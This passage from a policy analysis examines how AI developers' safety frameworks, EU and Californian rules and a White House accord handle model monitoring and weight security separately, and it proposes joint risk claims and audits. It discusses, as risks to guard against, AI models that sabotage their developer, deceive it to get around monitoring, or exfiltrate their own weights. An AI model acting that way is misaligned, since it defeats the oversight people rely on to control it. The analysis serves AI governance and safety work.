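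These limits also weaken over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needed 100,000 chips to train would need about 11,000 two years later for a training run of the same length. By then, other people might be able to train an equivalent model without stealing the weights.

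Chip limits therefore reduce harm without giving the developer back control over how the model is run. They help most against a thief who wants to automate AI research on a large scale, and least against one who needs the model only for a single attack.

### What early disclosure allows

Defenders can prepare for a stolen model only if they know about the theft. The developer can test its own copy of the model to decide whom to warn. It can also use that copy to look for flaws in widely used software and report them to the software's owners, giving them time to fix the flaws before the thief finds them.

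Anthropic has already given defenders a head start of this kind. As rud.is describes, when tests showed a large jump in its models' hacking abilities, the company held Mythos 5 back from general release and launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software. The developer decides how long defenders get before a planned release, but after a theft that time depends on how soon the developer notices and tells anyone.

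Suppose a software company needs 30 days to fix a serious flaw, and the thief will be ready to exploit it 45 days after the theft. If the developer warns the company on day 10, the company finishes the fix on day 40, five days before the thief is ready. If the warning comes on day 30, the company doesn't finish until day 60 and is exposed for 15 days. In practice, many flaws take far longer to fix because each customer has to install the update.

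Other defenders could also use the time. Cloud companies could watch for new customers who upload very large files, DNA synthesis firms could screen orders more strictly, and rival developers could look for the same intruder on their own networks. Governments could begin tracing the weights while few people have them.

However, a developer has strong reasons to keep quiet. Disclosure could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new attacks on the weakness the thief used, and it would show the thief that the developer had noticed. A confidential warning to governments and the most exposed organisations would avoid some of these risks. The experts behind the agenda by Gekker and colleagues ranked trusted systems for sharing threat and incident information second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. They ranked ready-made incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness.

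Disclosure between states would be more awkward. Amodei mentions White House steps towards an incident reporting hotline with China. Either government could use it to warn the other about a model stolen by criminals, whom both have reason to stop. If the United States suspected China of the theft, the hotline would be more useful for making a threat. The experts put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets first for importance. Deterrence works only if the developer can detect the theft and the government can show who was responsible.

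## Do company policies and laws tie claims about monitoring to the security of the weights?

If a developer discovers that someone has stolen its weights, its own policies and a few laws determine whether it must tell anyone or reconsider its safety claims. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities a model might develop and the precautions the company intends to take against each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover both weight security and misaligned models in their frameworks, but mostly under different headings. Lawmakers have partly copied this arrangement. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

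### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. For each of four kinds of dangerous ability, it describes Anthropic's own plans and recommends what every developer should be able to show. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals do, but does not promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. The first version was stricter. According to GovAI, it committed Anthropic to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

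The table simplifies the current recommendations.

| Ability or use | What a developer should show about theft | What it should show about the model's own behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people make known chemical or biological weapons | Theft would not make individuals or small teams much more dangerous | – |
| Helping experts develop new ones | The same for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4 | – |
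| Working in high-stakes settings while possibly misaligned | – | The model will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating research | The same even for teams backed by top-tier states, probably with security near SL4 | The model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

The recommendation on high-stakes settings depends most on control. Anthropic suggests restricting what models can reach, reviewing their code, monitoring their use, and testing whether they are able and inclined to commit sabotage. The recommendation does not cover theft, so a developer could meet it with excellent monitors and poorly protected weights.

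Once models can automate research, a developer has to argue both points. Anthropic's threshold for this is high. Its models would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress would have to accelerate dramatically for reasons probably connected with AI doing the research. Even then, the developer does not have to explain whether its claims about monitoring would still hold if someone stole the weights anyway.

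The suggested security level also looks too low for its purpose. SL4 should stop standard operations by leading states but not their top-priority ones, and a model that could automate AI research would presumably be a top priority. But Anthropic says the level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, so a developer could conclude that it needs more than SL4.

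In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard and gave a reason for keeping theft and sabotage apart. It wrote that the threats from models that could automate entry-level AI research generally depended on AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, not on weight theft. This makes sense for sabotage at Anthropic, but it does not cover what a thief could do with an automated researcher. Anthropic's current recommendation for more advanced models does cover this.

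The policy lets Anthropic use a model internally while a state could steal it, and by its own account of its security, Anthropic already does this. However, Anthropic would delay development if it had a model past the automated-research threshold, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. The delay would last until it could make a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations, including the one about theft. It would also delay if all its competitors at that level could make such arguments and it could not match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation has arisen.

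Anthropic's policy does not require it to reassess risks as soon as a model is stolen. The company promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Theft of an existing model is neither of these. Regular risk reports appear every three to six months, and the next one would presumably discuss the theft, though Anthropic might well act sooner.

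Anthropic's practical plans connect monitoring and weight security more closely than its recommendations do. The company wants to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders, and training that departs from its stated aims for the model. The same system would then look for both thieves and misaligned models. Anthropic's August risk report also lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by its own models, but its purpose there is to stop a misaligned model from escaping. The policy still has no step for assessing what a stolen model would do without the monitors.

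### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bases the required safeguards on what a model can do. A model with "High" abilities needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" abilities also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Which safeguards apply at the High level varies by subject. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarises the rules as follows:

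- High ability in biology or chemistry requires security controls and, for outside customers, protections against misuse.
- High ability in hacking requires the same and probably, for large-scale internal use, safeguards against misalignment.
- High ability in improving AI itself requires security controls.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model that was good at AI research but not at hacking would thus need protection from thieves, but not necessarily safeguards against its own misbehaviour. A model that was good at both would probably need both kinds of protection, but the rules don't address how a failure of one affects the other. Anthropic's recommendation on high-stakes misalignment covers misbehaviour but not theft.

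When AI Lab Watch wrote, OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to Critical abilities. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI temporarily slowed its scaling and mentioned a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, restricted network access and permissions across its research systems, and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI was also preparing another version of the framework.

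OpenAI wrote that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security all had to stay ahead of the risks of developing models internally. So in an emergency, the company worked on all three together. After the Hugging Face break-in, its main concern was a model getting out rather than a thief getting in, though tighter network access helps against both.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, puts measures to secure the weights in its section on misuse, next to safeguards for deployed models. A separate section covers misalignment and AI research ability. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, Frontier Risk welcomes a new and stricter standard, "Security Level 2+". If the number follows RAND's scale, as the security levels in earlier versions did, this standard is still far below what would stop a state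 from stealing the weights.

The company assesses each risk before precautions, chooses the precautions, assesses the "residual risk" and then decides whether to accept it. A developer could use this procedure to make a joint argument. But residual risk here means the risk that remains while the precautions are working, so to cover theft of the weights, the company would have to reassess the risk without its server-side safeguards. The company largely decides for itself whether to do this, since Frontier Risk finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

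### Legal duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

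Under the code, safety and security measures are separate commitments, but a company has to describe both in one report on each model and justify accepting the remaining risk. The company also has to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others it expects. The code treats a model that might steal its own weights as a kind of insider, so security staff have to consider misalignment as well as human attackers.

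The code also comes closest to requiring a company to revisit its assessment after a theft. A company that discovers that someone has taken its weights, or that a model has exfiltrated itself, should report this to the authorities within five days. It should also update its report on the model if it has reason to think that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. The code gives a serious incident as an example of such a reason. A justification that relied on monitoring would be hard to defend unchanged after a theft. But the code does not forbid internal use of a model that a state could steal, provided the company can justify the remaining risk.

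California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The law lists these separately and sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply while using a model whose weights a state could steal.

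The duty to report incidents shows the separation most clearly. As enacted, SB 53 requires a developer to report theft of the weights only if it results in death or injury. But a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. If a government stole a model and used it for espionage, the developer might not have to report the theft in California, even though the stolen copy would run without the monitoring that the reporting rule is meant to protect.

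It also matters which of a company's promises the law can enforce. Anthropic says that when legal requirements such as SB 53 differ from its scaling policy, it addresses them in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) similarly announced a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to cover the Californian law and the European code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its main policy. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the assessment of serious risks and cybersecurity.

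Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticises Anthropic's version of this arrangement, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin says that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic's strongest commitments about the models it uses internally are the ones a Californian court is least likely to enforce.

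### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text of the accord, in which the companies agreed to four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will check them independently, and a committee of independent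 board members will receive the reports.

None of the four layers mentions theft of the weights. The word "cybersecurity" appears, but as one of the areas where companies should watch what their models can do. An auditor could find every monitor working as intended without asking whether an intruder could copy the weights.

The companies can still close this gap. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies would hire an auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have the board committees meet by the January date to review compliance. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing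 internal controls. No new agreement would be needed if those auditing standards required auditors to report which attackers could take the weights.

The table compares the frameworks, laws and accord on the two main points.

| Document | Version or date | Status | Security and safeguards against misalignment | Internal use while a state could steal the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Voluntary | Apart for high-stakes misalignment, side by side for automated research | Allowed, with exceptions that depend on competitors |
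| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Voluntary | Depends on the ability; probably both for High hacking ability | Possible at High; Critical requires safeguards during development |
| Google DeepMind's framework | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Voluntary | Apart | For the company to judge |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | Separate commitments, one report | Allowed if the company can justify the risk |
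| SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Legal duty | Separate items in one framework | Allowed if consistent with the developer's framework |
| White House accord | September 29, 2026 | Voluntary | Covers monitoring and alignment, with no mention of weight theft | Not addressed |

### Who examines both?

Some people inside the companies have an overall view of the risks and safeguards. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different departments, recommends safeguards to the leadership, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, and at least 200 employees can read it without redactions. Any of these people could ask how a theft of the weights would change the conclusions about monitoring.

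Outsiders are less likely to be able to ask. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Reviewers see almost everything, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

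However, Anthropic selects reviewers for their experience in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, which is a different skill from breaking into a data centre. Since July it has also said explicitly that different reviewers may take different sections, as long as every section is reviewed. This is a sensible way to find the right expertise, but one reviewer could approve the monitoring and another the security without either considering the two together. A separate yearly review checks only whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures.

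The law does little to fill this gap. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. The accord does require an auditor, but it doesn't name a common one or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Six auditors could therefore each interpret "controls" differently.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is broader. It calls for outside auditors to have secure access to confidential information and to examine a company's practices as a whole, not only its individual models. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and wider social effects. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited inspection to continuous checking that could withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. One such audit could cover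 both monitoring and the security of the weights, though someone would still have to ask the auditor to combine the findings.

Mathur reports that Dario Amodei wants the law to require such an assessment earlier, before companies start training a frontier model or use it internally. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security risks. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei also wants evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's.

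The proposal's main advantage is its timing, because a company may already have held and used the weights for months before a pre-release assessment. But nobody can test the alignment of a model that does not exist yet, so the early assessment would have to rely on earlier models and on the planned training methods and monitoring. Security is easier to judge at that stage because the buildings, networks and staff are already in place.

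### One argument or two?

There are good reasons to treat monitoring and the security of the weights separately. Someone who can tell whether a model is deceiving its testers may know little about preventing theft, and security staff may be unable to judge an alignment test. Fewer people should read an account of how the weights could be stolen than the results of a monitoring test, because the account would help thieves. Separate duties also make it clear who is responsible for a failure. If one team had to show only that the model was safe overall, it could offset a weakness in security with an optimistic estimate of alignment.

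The case for a joint argument starts from the fact that two accurate reports can be misleading when read together. Suppose one auditor correctly confirms a 1% risk from the developer's monitored copies, and another correctly confirms that security meets its target of stopping criminals. If there is also a 20% chance that a state steals the model, and a theft would add 20 percentage points of risk, the total is 1% + 20% × 20% = 5% (again with invented figures). Neither report counts the 4 points that come from theft by a state.

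The two claims also depend on each other. Mathur notes that Claude is helping to write Anthropic's replacements for outside software. The company's confidence in its security therefore depends partly on its confidence in Claude and in the monitors that check Claude's code. Monitoring also depends on security, because an intruder who could change the monitoring software could make a misaligned model look harmless.

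The arguments for separation are mostly about who should do the work, and the arguments for joining are about what the company should conclude from it. Specialists can keep their separate teams, tests and confidential files while the company publishes one claim that says what its conclusion about monitoring assumes about security. With invented figures, it might read:

> As long as only we run this model, we estimate at most a 0.1% chance per year that it causes a catastrophe through sabotage. This estimate depends on our monitoring. We expect our security to stop criminal groups, but not a state that targets us. If the weights are stolen, we claim only that an unmodified copy is unlikely to attempt sabotage on its own initiative, and we will reassess the model within 14 days of discovering the theft.

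Publishing this would reveal little, since Anthropic already names the attackers it does not expect to stop. The company could share its estimate of the chance of theft, and the weaknesses behind that estimate, with regulators and reviewers only. A security auditor could test the claim about criminal groups, and a model evaluator could test the claim about unmodified copies, but one named executive should have to sign all three sentences.
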